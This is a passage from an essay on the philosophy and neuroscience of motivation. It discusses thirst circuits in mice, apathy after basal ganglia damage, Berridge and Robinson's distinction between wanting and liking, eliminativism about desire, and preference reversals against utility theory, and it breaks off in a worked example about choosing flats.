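In *Thirst-associated preoptic neurons encode an aversive motivational drive*, Allen and colleagues (2017) labelled neurons that water deprivation activates in the median preoptic nucleus, a nearby part of the same circuit. Stimulating these neurons made mice drink, and mice would also press a lever to interrupt the stimulation. This is evidence against the objection that the light merely triggered a drinking reflex, because a reflex does not explain why an animal would work to turn the stimulation off. The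 mice behaved as if the state was unpleasant, which fits the old idea that an animal acts to reduce a drive.

However, these neurons respond to more than the body's current need for water. *Thirst neurons anticipate the homeostatic consequences of eating and drinking* (Zimmerman et al., 2016) reports recordings of their activity in the subfornical organ of mice. When a thirsty mouse drank, activity fell well before the water could have changed its blood. When a mouse ate, activity rose before the food had made its blood saltier, and silencing the neurons reduced drinking with the meal. Cooling the mouth also lowered their activity, which may be why cold drinks relieve thirst so well.

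Hull was wrong if he meant that drive follows directly from a deficit in the tissues. A mouse that has just drunk is still dehydrated but has stopped seeking water, and the activity of the neurons predicts its behaviour better than the state of its blood does. Thirst and the need for water are therefore different states. Ordinary speech already allows for this, since we can say that a runner needs water but isn't thirsty.

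### From a few neurons to the whole brain

A mouse needs more than a small group of neurons to notice a signal, decide to respond and move its tongue. *Thirst regulates motivated behavior through modulation of brainwide neural population dynamics*, by Allen and colleagues (2019), followed the effects of thirst across the brain. They recorded about 24,000 neurons in 34 regions while 21 mice responded to signals that water was available, drank and gradually became sated. The signal set off activity that spread rapidly through the brain in thirsty mice, but it had much less effect in sated mice. The difference depended on a pattern of activity across many regions that was already present before the signal. When the experimenters stimulated the hypothalamic thirst neurons of sated mice, this pattern returned to what it had been before the mice drank.

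Sated mice have also been working longer than thirsty ones, so the difference between them may reflect tiredness or boredom. The stimulation makes this less plausible, because it would not have relieved the effects of an hour's work. But comparing thirsty mice with sated ones does not show that the brain-wide pattern is specific to thirst, and it could represent readiness to work for any reward.

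In *Neural landscape diffusion resolves conflicts between needs across time*, Richman and colleagues (2023) made mice both hungry and thirsty and placed food and water at equal distances. The mice chose one for a run of trials, then switched to the other at unpredictable moments. Neurons in many brain regions carried a persistent signal of the current goal, which the researchers could use to partly predict a mouse's next choice before it moved. The layout of food and water stayed the same when a mouse switched, so an observer who knew only the mouse's situation could not have predicted the switch.

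A thirsty animal also has to know what will relieve its thirst. *Incentive Learning vs Dead Sea Salt Experiment* describes an experiment in which hungry rats learned to pull a chain for food pellets and press a lever for sugar water, or the reverse. When the experimenters later made the rats thirsty and tested them with the chain and lever disconnected, only those that had previously tasted sugar water while thirsty favoured the action that had brought it. The other rats were just as thirsty but had apparently not learned that sugar water relieves thirst. This resembles the folk-psychological rule that a desire leads to action only together with a belief, though calling what the rats learned a "belief" is a further step.

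### One thirst or two

People can become thirsty because their blood is too salty or because they have lost too much fluid, for example through bleeding or vomiting. An animal with salty blood does best with pure water, but one that has lost fluid also needs salt. *The cellular basis of distinct thirst modalities* (Pool et al., 2020) found that the two conditions activate different combinations of neurons in mice. Stimulating the cells associated with salty blood gave the mice an appetite for water in particular, while stimulating those associated with fluid loss gave them a less specific appetite for fluids.

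Miller's single variable is therefore too simple. If salt injections and fluid loss produce partly different states, animals given different treatments can drink the same amount of water and still differ on another measure. This may not explain the problem with his own measures, since his rats may have differed in other ways. Thirst, like jade, can be real and still come in two kinds, but psychologists should stop treating it as one quantity when the difference matters, such as when predicting whether an animal will choose salty water.

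### Thirst in people

Nobody has used light to switch on thirst neurons in a person, so the human evidence is less direct. *Neuroimaging of genesis and satiation of thirst and an interoceptor-driven theory of origins of primary consciousness* (Denton et al., 1999) describes brain scans of ten men who were made thirsty with an infusion of strong salt solution, then rinsed their mouths and later drank as much as they wanted. Blood flow in parts of the cingulate cortex, on the inner surface of the brain's hemispheres, correlated with the men's reports of thirst. Some of this activity continued after they rinsed their mouths but disappeared soon after they drank, when the water had barely begun to dilute their blood. The timing resembles what Zimmerman and colleagues later found in mice. But the study had only ten men and no way to change the activity directly, so it shows where brain activity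 correlates with thirst, not what causes drinking.

Patients who lack thirst provide better evidence about causes. Damage near the front of the hypothalamus can leave a person with dangerously salty blood and no wish to drink. In *Adipsic hypernatremia without hypothalamic lesions accompanied by autoantibodies to subfornical organ* (2017), Hiyama and colleagues described patients with the same condition whose brain scans showed no such damage. Their blood contained antibodies that bound to the subfornical organ, and mice injected with the antibodies drank less. This connects the patients' lack of thirst to the structure that Oka and colleagues stimulated.

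Doctors often tell such patients to drink a fixed amount each day, and many manage it. They drink without being thirsty, because they want to stay well or think they should. Thirst is therefore not the only motive for drinking. If a neighbour saw one of these patients empty a glass and inferred that she was thirsty, a fact about her would make him wrong, even if he never learned it.

### How far thirst passes

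Attributing thirst improves prediction, most clearly when circumstances change. Knowing that a rat is thirsty lets someone predict that it will tolerate a bitter taste, which they couldn't predict from knowing only that it usually drinks at noon. Some inner states also vary with thirst and not with hunger, although there are at least two of them and part of the brain-wide pattern may not be specific to thirst. Changing those states can increase or decrease drinking. Scarantino (2025), in *Motivational constructs*, treats this as enough to make thirst a cause on the interventionist account, and the experiments on mice support him.

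Careful observers with all this evidence would agree that a stimulated mouse is thirsty and wants to drink, and that a patient without thirst does not. As with the mouse and its cheese, Dennett's rival interpreters might still disagree about exactly what the stimulated mouse wants, which could be water, a cool wet mouth or an end to an unpleasant state.

Lewis's account describes the result better than the claim, which an eliminativist might make, that neuroscientists have replaced thirst with neurons in the subfornical organ. The ordinary idea of thirst specifies a causal role, and researchers have found much of what fills it. They identified the neurons by asking which cells make an animal seek water, and what they found mostly fits what people already meant by "thirst". They corrected the ordinary idea in places, by separating thirst from dehydration and dividing it into two kinds, just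 as chemists have corrected ordinary ideas about water without showing that there is none.

### Ambition and loyalty

Psychologists have modelled broader motives on thirst, but thirst was easier to study. The body has to keep its water and salt within narrow limits, which gave physiologists a place to start looking. *Motivated behaviour*, a university textbook chapter, points out that much human motivation does not regulate anything in this way. The desire for promotion, for example, has not been linked to a falling level of anything in the blood. Mice also get thirsty, so researchers could access the circuit in their brains and change it, but they have no animal model of political ambition.

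The causes and effects of thirst are also easy to list without mentioning thirst. A technician can measure hours without water and millilitres drunk, whatever he thinks about motives. The effects of loyalty are harder to list this way. Out of loyalty, the woman with a brother across town might lend him money, refuse to lend him money, lie to the police for him or persuade him to confess. These acts have little in common except that a loyal sister might do them, so an experimenter would need to understand her loyalty to list them, and could not count Miller's arrows without that list.

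Sober's test could still apply to ambition. Researchers could ask whether people who work late are also more likely than others in the same circumstances to seek promotion and to move to another city for a better job. A correlation would point to something these people share, but it could be ambition, debt or a wish to get away from their families. Experimenters could settle such a question for thirst by switching on a group of cells, but nobody yet knows whether ambition has a comparable group.

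## Apathy, and wanting without liking

Damage deep in the brain can take away almost every kind of motivation at once, although nobody has found neurons that switch a person's ambition on or off. Some people with damage to the basal ganglia, a group of paired structures beneath the cortex, will sit for hours doing nothing, even though they can still walk, talk and reason. They will get up and wash if someone tells them to.

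Laplane and Dubois (2001), in *Auto-Activation Deficit*, described this condition as a distinct syndrome. It affects thought and feeling as well as behaviour, and outside stimulation can completely reverse it. Patients typically say their minds are empty when nothing is stimulating them, a symptom doctors can miss.

A paralysed woman might lie still all day thinking about visiting her brother, but a woman with auto-activation deficit would apparently not think of it until someone mentioned him. If her husband told her to go, she could still find the bus stop and choose the right bus. She would have lost much of what starts behaviour but kept what directs it towards a particular outcome.

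*Athymhormia and Disorders of Motivation in Basal Ganglia Disease* proposes that motivation is a separate function between emotion and action, and assigns it to circuits centred on part of the basal ganglia. Riveros, Bakchine and colleagues (2019), in *Fronto-Subcortical Circuits for Cognition and Motivation*, reported a patient whose thinking and motivation recovered separately, which fits that proposal. The anatomy described in *Apathy in Parkinson's Disease* also fits, because the basal ganglia form loops with different parts of the cortex, including one loop for movement and another for emotion and reward. Damage could therefore stop a person from acting on what she cares about, even though she still cares and is still able to act.

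### Squeezing for money

In *Disconnecting force from money*, Schmidt and colleagues (2008) tested for such a break with a handgrip. They compared thirteen patients with auto-activation deficit, who had damage to the basal ganglia on both sides, with thirteen unmedicated patients with Parkinson's disease, which deprives part of the basal ganglia of the signalling chemical dopamine and often makes people apathetic too. In one task, the experimenters told the patients how hard to squeeze. In the other, they offered different sums of money, and the patients' winnings depended on how hard they squeezed. The experimenters also measured skin conductance, which rises when people sweat with excitement.

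Both groups could squeeze, and they responded similarly to the instructions. Their skin also reacted similarly to the money. But only the patients with Parkinson's disease squeezed harder when offered more.

Thirteen patients is a small sample, and skin conductance is a crude measure, since it registers arousal and a large sum might arouse someone who doesn't want it. Still, the result counts against two simple explanations of the patients' idleness, that they can't act and that nothing affects them. It also shows that some outside stimuli work better than others, since the instruction had its normal effect and the offer of money did not.

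Folk psychology does not explain this difference well. If a patient squeezed on instruction because he wanted to please the experimenter, it is unclear why a desire for money had so little effect. Perhaps an instruction gives him a goal without his having to want anything. That would fit Carruthers's claim that desires and goals are different states.

It is also unclear whether the patient wanted the larger sum more than the smaller one. If a desire is just a disposition to do what one believes will bring something about, he didn't, because he could have squeezed harder for the larger sum and didn't. Someone who thinks desire is mainly a matter of feeling might say he did want it but couldn't act on the desire. In most people feeling and action go together, so for them nobody has to choose between these answers.

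Even in people without brain damage, reward can affect effort in ways they cannot report. Pessiglione, Schmidt and colleagues (2007), in *How the Brain Translates Money into Force*, found that people squeezed harder for larger sums even when they could not say how much was at stake. *Why Don't You Try Harder?* describes the opposite mismatch in people with depression, who felt that they had tried harder for larger sums but did not squeeze harder. They did squeeze harder in response to pictures or other stimuli that aroused emotion, so they were physically able to do so. People can therefore underestimate or overestimate their own motivation.

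### Dopamine and effort

Researchers can use drugs to change motivation and see what follows. *Dopamine reverses reward insensitivity in apathy following globus pallidus lesions* (Adam, Leff and colleagues, 2013) describes one patient who became profoundly apathetic after damage to the globus pallidus, part of the basal ganglia. In two tests that used eye movements to measure decisions, the patient was insensitive to reward, and dopamine treatment reversed this. Comparing the same patient before and after treatment avoids the differences in brain damage between patients. But this was a single case, and because the drug reaches the whole brain, the study cannot show which part was responsible for the change.

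Apathy could mean caring too little about rewards or minding effort too much. A single refusal fits both, but researchers can separate them by varying reward and effort independently. One simple model of the choice is

log odds of accepting an offer = c + a × reward − b × effort

where a is sensitivity to reward, b is sensitivity to effort and c is a general readiness to say yes. Suppose a healthy person has a = 1 and b = 1, while a patient has a = 0.5 and b = 1. Raising the reward by two units multiplies the healthy person's odds of accepting by about 7.4 and the patient's by only 2.7. Raising the effort by two units divides both people's odds by 7.4.

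*Dissociation of reward and effort sensitivity in methcathinone-induced Parkinsonism* (Chong, Bonnelle and colleagues, 2017) reports on patients who had damaged parts of their basal ganglia by taking methcathinone, a stimulant. These patients were less sensitive to reward than healthy people but just as sensitive to effort.

However, a shortage of dopamine does not always stop rewards from having an effect. Schmidt and colleagues tested patients with Parkinson's disease who were short of dopamine and taking no medication to replace it, and the patients still squeezed harder for more money. They may have had enough dopamine left, but the result still makes it risky to equate a desire for money with the amount of dopamine in someone's brain.

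### Riding into a storm

Doctors have also produced something like motivation by stimulating the brain directly. *The will to persevere induced by electrical stimulation of the human cingulate gyrus* (Parvizi, Rangarajan and colleagues, 2013) describes two men with epilepsy who had electrodes in their brains to locate the source of their seizures. When doctors passed a current through the anterior midcingulate cortex, towards the front of the brain's inner surface, both men expected a challenge and felt determined to overcome it.

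*Electric Brain Stimulation Triggers Eye-of-the-Tiger Effect* (Yong, 2013) reports that one man compared the feeling to heading for a storm on the far side of a hill and wondering how to get through it. He found it more positive than negative, and described it as an urge to "push harder". The other man's heart beat more strongly, and he worried that something bad was about to happen but felt he had to fight through it. Neither man felt this way when the experimenters only pretended to switch on the current, or when they stimulated a point five millimetres away.

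The pretended trials make it unlikely that the men were only telling the doctors what they wanted to hear. But the experimenters recorded what the men felt, not whether they would have worked longer at a difficult task. The depressed patients who felt that they had tried harder show why that difference matters. The feeling also had no particular object. A thirsty mouse under stimulation seeks water, whereas these men felt determined to get through something, which one of them described using the image of a storm. A desire is ordinarily for something, so the current seems to have produced part of what motivation involves, but not a complete motive.

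Other evidence suggests that this region does affect behaviour. According to Quanta Magazine's *Inside a Brain Circuit, the Will to Press On* (2013), rodents with damage to their version of the anterior cingulate give up looking for food sooner. Neuroscientists disagree about which network the current reached. Parvizi and colleagues treated the "salience network", which responds to whatever matters to a person at the time, as identical to the cingulo-opercular network. Steven Petersen, who studies the latter, thinks they are separate but neighbouring networks.

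Parvizi's group has since stimulated many more people. Lyu, Allen and colleagues (2026), in the preprint *Causal Mapping of Bodily Awareness and Mesoscale Circuit Organization in the Human Cingulate and Precuneus*, analysed 660 sites in 63 patients. They kept only responses that patients reported again when the stimulation was repeated and that grew stronger with the current. About 13 per cent of the sites produced complex experiences, but this category includes sensations of floating in space as well as the will to persevere, so the figure does not measure how common the will to persevere is. Sites a few millimetres apart often produced quite different experiences, or none, depending on what each site was connected to. It would therefore be a mistake to locate determination in a single spot in the brain.

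### Wanting and liking

Kent Berridge and Terry Robinson, psychologists at the University of Michigan, argue that the brain produces wanting and liking separately, even though people usually want what they expect to like.

They use "liking" to mean the pleasure of having a reward. In rats they infer it from the face and paws. A rat sticks out its tongue and licks its paws when it tastes something sweet, and gapes and shakes its head when it tastes something bitter. They use "wanting", which they write in quotation marks, to mean what they call incentive salience, the pull that makes a reward, or a cue for it, attractive and hard to ignore. The smell of bread can have this pull on a man who was not thinking about food and has no plan to eat.

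In *What is the role of dopamine in reward*, Berridge and Robinson (1998) considered whether dopamine produces pleasure, teaches an animal what to expect or supplies incentive salience. They reviewed earlier work and tested which parts of reward remained in animals after depleting their dopamine. They concluded that dopamine supplies incentive salience and is not responsible for pleasure or learning.

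In *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On* (2024), Robinson and Berridge restate their view that drugs can make a vulnerable person's dopamine system lastingly more sensitive, so that she wants the drug more without liking it more. *Can the incentive-sensitization theory of addiction incorporate addiction to opioid drugs?* adds that her urges to take the drug can persist for years after she stops, even if she likes it less than she did.

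The fact that some addicts take drugs without enjoying them doesn't establish this theory, because they might do so out of habit, to escape withdrawal or because they have lost some control over their impulses. Other theories of addiction rely on these explanations. Researchers can test more directly in animals whether wanting can occur without liking. *Wanting what hurts* describes rats that became attracted to something that hurt them after experimenters paired it with stimulation of certain neurons in the amygdala. It is hard to describe these rats as pursuing pleasure. But no addicted person has had this kind of stimulation, so it is uncertain how far the result applies to people.

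### The salt lever

Mike Robinson and Berridge's *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"* (2013) reports an experiment that separates wanting from the memory of pleasure. They trained twelve rats in a cage where a metal lever sometimes came out of the wall with a sound. Each time, a tube squirted salt solution three times as salty as seawater into the rat's mouth. The rats found this disgusting and soon turned away when the lever appeared. A lever on the opposite wall signaled sugar water, and they approached and nibbled it. A third lever was followed by nothing, and they ignored it.

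After at least fifty pairings, the experimenters injected the rats with two drugs that mimic severe salt deficiency. None of the rats had ever been short of salt. The next day the salt lever came out, but no salt followed. The first time it appeared, the rats went to it and sniffed and gnawed it. They treated the sugar lever much as before and still ignored the third lever. Once their salt levels had returned to normal, the salt lever attracted them much less.

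The rats could not have learned this from experience. A standard learning theory holds that an animal gives each cue a value V and corrects it after every reward r:

new V = V + α(r − V)

The difference r − V is the prediction error, and α is the speed of learning. Suppose the lever has a value of −4 and salt is now worth +4 to the rat. With α = 0.2, the lever's value after each new taste of salt would be about −2.4, −1.1, −0.1 and +0.7. The rat would have to taste salt four more times before the lever attracted it, but the actual rats approached the lever before tasting salt again.

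Robinson and Berridge instead calculate the lever's pull at the moment the animal meets it. Leaving out a term for later rewards, their model is

pull of the cue = learned value + log κ

where κ represents the state of the animal's brain and body. In the state in which the rat was trained, κ is 1 and its logarithm is zero, so a lever with a learned value of −2 repels the rat. If κ rises to 150, its natural logarithm is about 5, and the pull becomes +3. The addition is important because multiplying −2 by any positive number would leave it negative.

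This formula describes the reversal but doesn't fully explain it. The sugar lever became no more attractive, so κ cannot simply amplify the attraction of every cue. Something has to connect the lack of salt with the salt lever in particular. Robinson and Berridge suggest that it is the rat's memory of what the salt tasted like, which is separate from its memory of how unpleasant the taste was.

The experiment shows that an animal can want something it has only ever disliked. It does not show wanting without liking. Before tasting the salt again, more than 80 per cent of the rats licked or stuck out their tongues at the lever, as if it were already pleasant, and when they later tasted the salt, they seemed to like it.

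It also doesn't show that wanting always adjusts at once. *Incentive Learning vs Dead Sea Salt Experiment* describes thirsty rats that favoured the lever for sugar water only if they had previously drunk sugar water while thirsty. It also describes rats that had learned to press a lever for food while hungry. When they were full, they still pressed the lever often but seldom opened the flap to where the food would be. Saying simply that these rats wanted food, or that they didn't, would be misleading, because pressing the lever depended on what they had learned about food, while opening the flap depended more on how they felt at the time.

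### Disputes about dopamine

Many neuroscientists think that dopamine neurons signal the prediction error, and that desires come from what an animal has learned. The salt experiment refutes the simplest version of this view, in which a cue's value can change only through new experience of the reward. The result is compatible with a version in which the animal remembers that the lever means salt and works out what salt is worth to it now. Dopamine can still be involved in learning in that version.

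Recordings from dopamine neurons are consistent with both sides of the dispute. *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium* reports that when rats with normal salt levels tasted salt, the activity of these neurons fell below its baseline. In rats that lacked salt, it rose higher than it did for sugar. One would expect this if the neurons made salt attractive, but also if the rat was learning from their activity that salt was now good.

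The human evidence supports part of Berridge and Robinson's distinction. *Opioid antagonism modulates wanting-related frontostriatal connectivity* cites earlier findings that winning or losing an everyday item, such as a candle or a battery, has different effects on how much people want it and how much they like it. In its own experiment, 116 volunteers received a drug that blocks opioid receptors, one that blocks dopamine receptors or a placebo, and then rated how much they wanted and liked such items. Blocking the opioid receptors lowered their ratings of wanting, so wanting does not depend on dopamine alone. Berridge could reply that someone who rates her desire for batteries is making a considered judgement, not reporting the pull of a cue. That is reasonable, but it means that "wanting" in his sense covers only some of what people ordinarily call wanting.

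### Churchland's case against desire

Churchland might welcome these findings, because he expects folk psychology to fail like this. In 1981 he argued that it leaves much of mental life unexplained, including sleep, mental illness, learning and how people catch a ball on the run. He also argued that it has hardly improved in 2,500 years and explains less than it once did, since people no longer attribute desires to the wind and the sea. Finally, he saw no sign that its categories would match those of neuroscience. He concluded that beliefs and desires probably do not exist, just as there is no phlogiston, the substance chemists once thought burning wood released.

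Horgan and Woodward (1985) answered each complaint in *Folk Psychology is Here to Stay*. Their reply to the first was that nobody can tell in advance what a theory ought to explain, so a theory about why people act need not explain sleep. Critics once expected theories of light to account for facts about the eye, and faulted Lavoisier's chemistry for not explaining why metals shine.

This reply works less well for apathy. Folk psychology is supposed to explain why people act or fail to act, yet it does little to explain a man who squeezes a handle harder when told to but not when the prize is larger. Horgan and Woodward's other reply to the same complaint is more useful here. They point out that psychologists have built successful theories from concepts derived from folk psychology. The researchers who studied apathy did this when they asked whether their patients valued the money, understood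 the instructions and minded the effort.

Horgan and Woodward doubt that folk psychology has been stagnant. People now explain behaviour by unconscious motives, and by circumstances where their ancestors might have cited character. Horgan and Woodward also think the charge of stagnation applies the wrong standard, because most people use folk psychology to explain particular acts, not to discover new laws. People have explained camels' deaths by lack of water for thousands of years, and the age of that explanation is no reason to doubt it. The distinction between wanting and liking answers the charge even better, because it began with two everyday ideas and led to an experiment with a surprising result.

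Churchland relied most on the failure of desires to match the categories of neuroscience. Horgan and Woodward agree that a neat match is unlikely, but deny that desires need one to exist. Following Davidson, they suggest that each particular desire could be a particular event in the brain, even if no law connects desires in general with one kind of brain event. The woman's wish to see her brother on Sunday could be one pattern of activity, and her wish to see him a month later could be a different one.

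They are right that Churchland's conclusion does not follow from a failure to match. But their reply shows only that desires could exist, and Churchland had an answer to such replies. Alchemists explained how metals behave by appealing to spirits within them. A defender of alchemy could have said that a spirit is whatever plays the right role in a metal, and that chemistry need not contain anything that matches it. If that would have been a bad defence of spirits, it is a bad defence of desires unless there is independent evidence that something plays the role.

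Some critics have tried to refute eliminativism without such evidence, by arguing that anyone who asserts that there are no beliefs must believe what he asserts, and so contradicts himself. This argument assumes the theory in dispute. Churchland compared it to arguing that someone who denies the existence of a vital spirit must be dead, since no one could live without one.

### Desire as a reward signal

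Timothy Schroeder agrees that desire must match neuroscience and thinks that it can. In *Three Faces of Desire* (2004), he notes that desires are connected with action, pleasure and reward, and argues that reward is the essential one. On his theory, to want something is for one's brain to treat it as a reward, meaning that perceiving it or thinking that it has happened helps to drive a learning signal that makes the brain more likely to repeat whatever came before. The woman wants to see her brother if the sight of him at the door contributes to that signal. The same signal normally affects how she acts and feels, which is why people came to associate desire with action and pleasure.

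Schroeder can explain auto-activation deficit clearly. A patient could still want money, because his brain still treats it as a reward, even though damage prevents the desire from affecting his grip. The skin responses are consistent with this, although they do not measure a learning signal. Someone who defines desire by action has to say the desire has gone or weakened, which makes it harder to explain why the money still affected him.

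However, Schroeder locates the learning signal in the dopamine system, and Berridge and Robinson deny that dopamine's function is learning. If they are right, he has identified either the wrong part of the brain or the wrong function for it. He could keep his definition and look for the learning signal elsewhere. But the salt experiment raises a further difficulty, because the rats' attraction to the lever changed before they had received any reward in their new state. Schroeder could say that the injections had already changed what their brains would treat as a reward, and that this was the change in desire. That seems a fair description of their desire for salt, but it is less clear that it covers their attraction to the lever, which was metal and had never tasted of salt.

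Schroeder's theory also treats reward, one part of the everyday idea of desire, as the whole. If reward, attraction and pleasure usually go together but can separate, a theory that makes attraction essential seems to have as good a claim to the word "desire". Schroeder can answer that people used the word "water" before they knew its composition, and that chemists did not choose arbitrarily when they identified water with H₂O. That composition explains water's other familiar properties. Whether a learning signal similarly explains the other features of desire depends on the outcome of the dispute about dopamine.

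### Keep, split or drop

None of these findings gives a good reason to drop the concept of desire altogether. Chemists gave up phlogiston after finding that burning wood takes in oxygen and that nothing in it does what phlogiston was supposed to do. Neuroscientists, by contrast, have found states that do much of what desires are supposed to do, including making animals approach things, work for them and enjoy them, but they have not found one state that does all of this. Nobody concluded that thirst did not exist when the brain states behind it also turned out to be more varied than people had thought.

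An eliminativist could object that this concedes the main point, because if "desire" covers several states with different causes, a completed neuroscience will include those states but not desire. That prediction may well be right, but scientists can do without a word even when everyday statements that use it are true. Mineralogists can describe jadeite and nephrite without using the word "jade", and it is still true that some shops sell jade.

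The findings do show that the folk-psychological rule about action is incomplete. The rule is that people act in ways they believe will satisfy their desires. The rats gnawed a lever even though gnawing it had never given them salt, so no sensible belief about how to get salt explains what they did. Churchland was right that some behaviour that looks goal-directed does not fit the rule. But the rule can still hold for a woman who looks up the bus timetable before visiting her brother. She changes her route when the timetable changes, and mere attraction to a cue would not explain that.

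It is therefore best to split the concept of motivation only when its parts don't occur together. Most of the time, a person who wants something is drawn to it, expects to like it and will make an effort to get it, so using one word for all three does little harm. But asking whether a patient with auto-activation deficit wants to see her brother invites an argument about the word "wants". Her doctor would learn more by asking whether she is glad when her brother visits, whether she ever suggests going to see him and whether she would get on the bus if somebody told her to, because each question can be answered and the answers may well differ.

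## Preference reversals and the search for a scale of value

The woman with a brother across town could spend Sunday afternoon visiting him, going to the cinema or reading at home, but she can do only one. Economists describe such choices with a utility function, which assigns a number to each option and always gives the highest to the one she chooses. If her brain contains such numbers, all her motives feed into one real quantity. Her motives might still be real if the numbers exist only in an economist's notes, but they need not combine into a single quantity.

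### What the theorem proves

With only a few options, anyone can construct a utility function. Suppose she would choose her brother over the cinema, the cinema over the book, and her brother over the book. Give each option the number of others she would choose it over, which makes 2 for her brother, 1 for the cinema and 0 for the book. Her choices now always go to the higher number. This works for any finite list, provided that she can compare every pair and her preferences never go round in a circle. If she chose the book over her brother but left her other choices unchanged, the numbers would have to satisfy

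u(brother) > u(cinema) > u(book) > u(brother)

and no numbers do. A representation theorem is a proof of this kind, showing that anyone whose choices meet certain conditions behaves as if she were maximizing some set of numbers. The numbers 200, 1 and 0 would represent her choices just as well as 2, 1 and 0, so they reveal nothing about how much more she wants one thing than another.

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern obtained more informative numbers by considering gambles. They needed two further conditions. One is continuity: if she prefers A to B and B to C, some gamble between A and C must be exactly as good to her as B. The other is independence: if she prefers A to B, she must also prefer a gamble that offers A or C to one that offers B or C with the same probabilities. If her choices meet all the conditions, she always takes the gamble with the higher expected utility, which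 is

p₁u₁ + p₂u₂ + …

where each p is the probability of an outcome and each u is its utility. To find her numbers, an economist could set the visit at 1 and the book at 0, then ask what chance of the visit, with the book as the alternative, would be as good to her as a certain trip to the cinema. If she says 70 per cent, the cinema has a utility of 0.7. Once he has chosen the 0 and the 1, he has no further freedom in assigning the numbers.

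The theorem does not imply that she calculates anything or that something in her brain has the value 0.7. Milton Friedman compared people who make economic decisions to an expert billiards player, who plays as if he had a sophisticated grasp of geometry but need not have one. Hayden and Niv (2021), in *The case against economic values in the orbitofrontal cortex*, point out that economists have usually claimed only that people choose as if they assigned such numbers to their options, while many neuroscientists have assumed that the numbers are in the brain.

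The idea of an inner scale is much older than the theorem. In 1738 Daniel Bernoulli discussed a game in which someone tosses a coin until it lands heads, and wins $1 if that happens on the first toss, $2 on the second, $4 on the third and so on. Each possible result adds 50 cents to the average winnings, so the average is infinite, yet people will not pay even $10 to play. Bernoulli proposed that the subjective value of money grows like its logarithm. For a player with no other money, the game would then be worth

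(1/4) ln 2 + (2/8) ln 2 + (3/16) ln 2 + … = ln 2

which is the value of a certain $2. But Hayden and Niv report that a curve that flattens fast enough to explain what people pay for this game does not fit their other choices. That is awkward for anyone who thinks the curve describes something in people's heads, because the same inner quantity should govern more than one kind of choice.

### Two bets

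Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, tested this by asking people about the same bets in two ways. One of their pairs was:

| Bet | Chance of winning | Win | Otherwise lose | Average result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe bet | 99% | $4 | $1 | $3.95 |
| Long shot | 33% | $16 | $2 | $3.94 |

They predicted that many people would choose the safe bet over the long shot but, if they owned tickets for both, would ask a higher price for the long shot. No utility function allows this. Someone's lowest selling price for a ticket should be exactly as good to her as playing the bet. So if she prefers the safe bet, she must also prefer its price to the long shot's price, and since she prefers more money to less, the safe bet's price must be higher.

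In the first experiment, 173 male students made hypothetical choices between the bets in each pair, and about an hour later they priced the bets one at a time. Of these students, 127 priced the long shot higher in every pair where they had chosen the safe bet. The students were not indifferent between the bets, since their choices averaged 2.94 on a scale of strength of preference from 1 to 4, and the choices they later contradicted were as strong as the others.

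Carelessness does not explain the results either. Across the pairs, people chose the safe bet and priced the long shot higher 42.5 per cent of the time, but did the opposite only 3.1 per cent of the time. Lichtenstein and Slovic considered a model in which a share p of the true preferences are for the safe bet, and people make random errors when choosing and when pricing. Under that model, the data from the first experiment imply that

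p(1 − p) = 0.295

But p(1 − p) is never more than 0.25, which it reaches when p is one half, so the model cannot be right.

Another experiment used real money. Fourteen students went through the bets three times, heard their earlier answers and then made final decisions. To encourage honest prices, the experimenter used a roulette wheel to pick a counteroffer. If the counteroffer was at least as high as the student's price, the student sold the bet for that amount. Otherwise, he played it. A student who asked too much could therefore miss a sale he would have liked. Even so, six students reversed every time they had chosen the safe bet, and five more did so sometimes.

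Lichtenstein and Slovic interviewed one student who had chosen the safe bet three times but had finally priced it at 400 points and the long shot at 550. An experimenter could sell him the long shot for 550 points, let him swap it for the safe bet, which he preferred, and buy that back for 400. He would again own neither bet but would have lost 150 points. He might refuse to buy at 550, though, since people usually ask more for a thing than they would pay for it. Of the 11 students interviewed, six changed an answer after a little persuasion and three only after hearing about this series of trades. The other two insisted that their answers reflected how they felt about the bets.

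Lichtenstein and Slovic think that people price a bet by starting from the amount they could win and reducing it to allow for everything else. They usually reduce it too little, which hardly matters for the safe bet but makes the long shot seem valuable. When people choose between bets, they have no such starting point. A further experiment with 49 pairs of bets supports this explanation. The larger the loss on the long shot compared with the loss on the safe bet, the more people chose the safe bet, but this difference had no effect on prices. The relative size of the wins affected prices but had almost no effect on choices.

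### Attempts to explain the reversals away

In *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*, Lichtenstein and Slovic found the same preference reversals among patrons of a Las Vegas casino, even for bets that lost money on average.

The economists David Grether and Charles Plott wrote that they designed the experiments in *Economic Theory of Choice and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon* (1979) to "discredit the psychologists' works as applied to economics". But as Collins and James (2015) note, the reversals persisted despite Grether and Plott's changes to the method. Grether and Plott even found more reversals when people had money at stake, although other economists have since questioned how they measured this.

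A defender of utility could attribute some of the reversals to the roulette wheel, but not all of them. A seller does not know which counteroffer will come up, so naming a price is itself a gamble. The method guarantees honest prices only from people who satisfy the independence condition, and someone could violate that condition while still having a definite ranking of the bets. However, the students in the first experiment never faced the wheel. They only named the price at which they would be indifferent, and they reversed more often than the students who used the wheel.

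Experience seems to matter more. Collins and James report that Cox and Grether reduced the number of reversals in 1996. In some experiments with repetition and feedback, the remaining reversals went in both directions about equally often, as one would expect from random errors. Practice may have helped people express a ranking they already had, or it may have taught people without a ranking which prices lose them money. To tell these explanations apart, an experimenter could check whether practice brings each person's prices into line with her own earlier choices or just moves everyone towards the same prices.

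### One ranking or none

The reversals show that no single ranking determines both what people choose and what they charge. A person could still have a stored ranking that determines her choices and be bad at translating it into dollars. Lichtenstein and Slovic came to the more radical view, which Hayden and Niv also favour, that people construct their preferences when asked rather than looking them up. Someone may give the same answer every time because this process tends to produce the same result.

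Prices alone cannot decide between these views, but if her choices went in a circle, that would count against even a ranking that determined only choices. Suppose the woman is comparing flats two at a time. She takes the cheaper one if the rents differ by more than £50, and otherwise the one nearer her work.

| Flat | Monthly rent | Journey to work |
|---|---|---|
| A | £500 | 30 minutes |
| B | £540 | 20 minutes |
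| C | £580 | 10 minutes |

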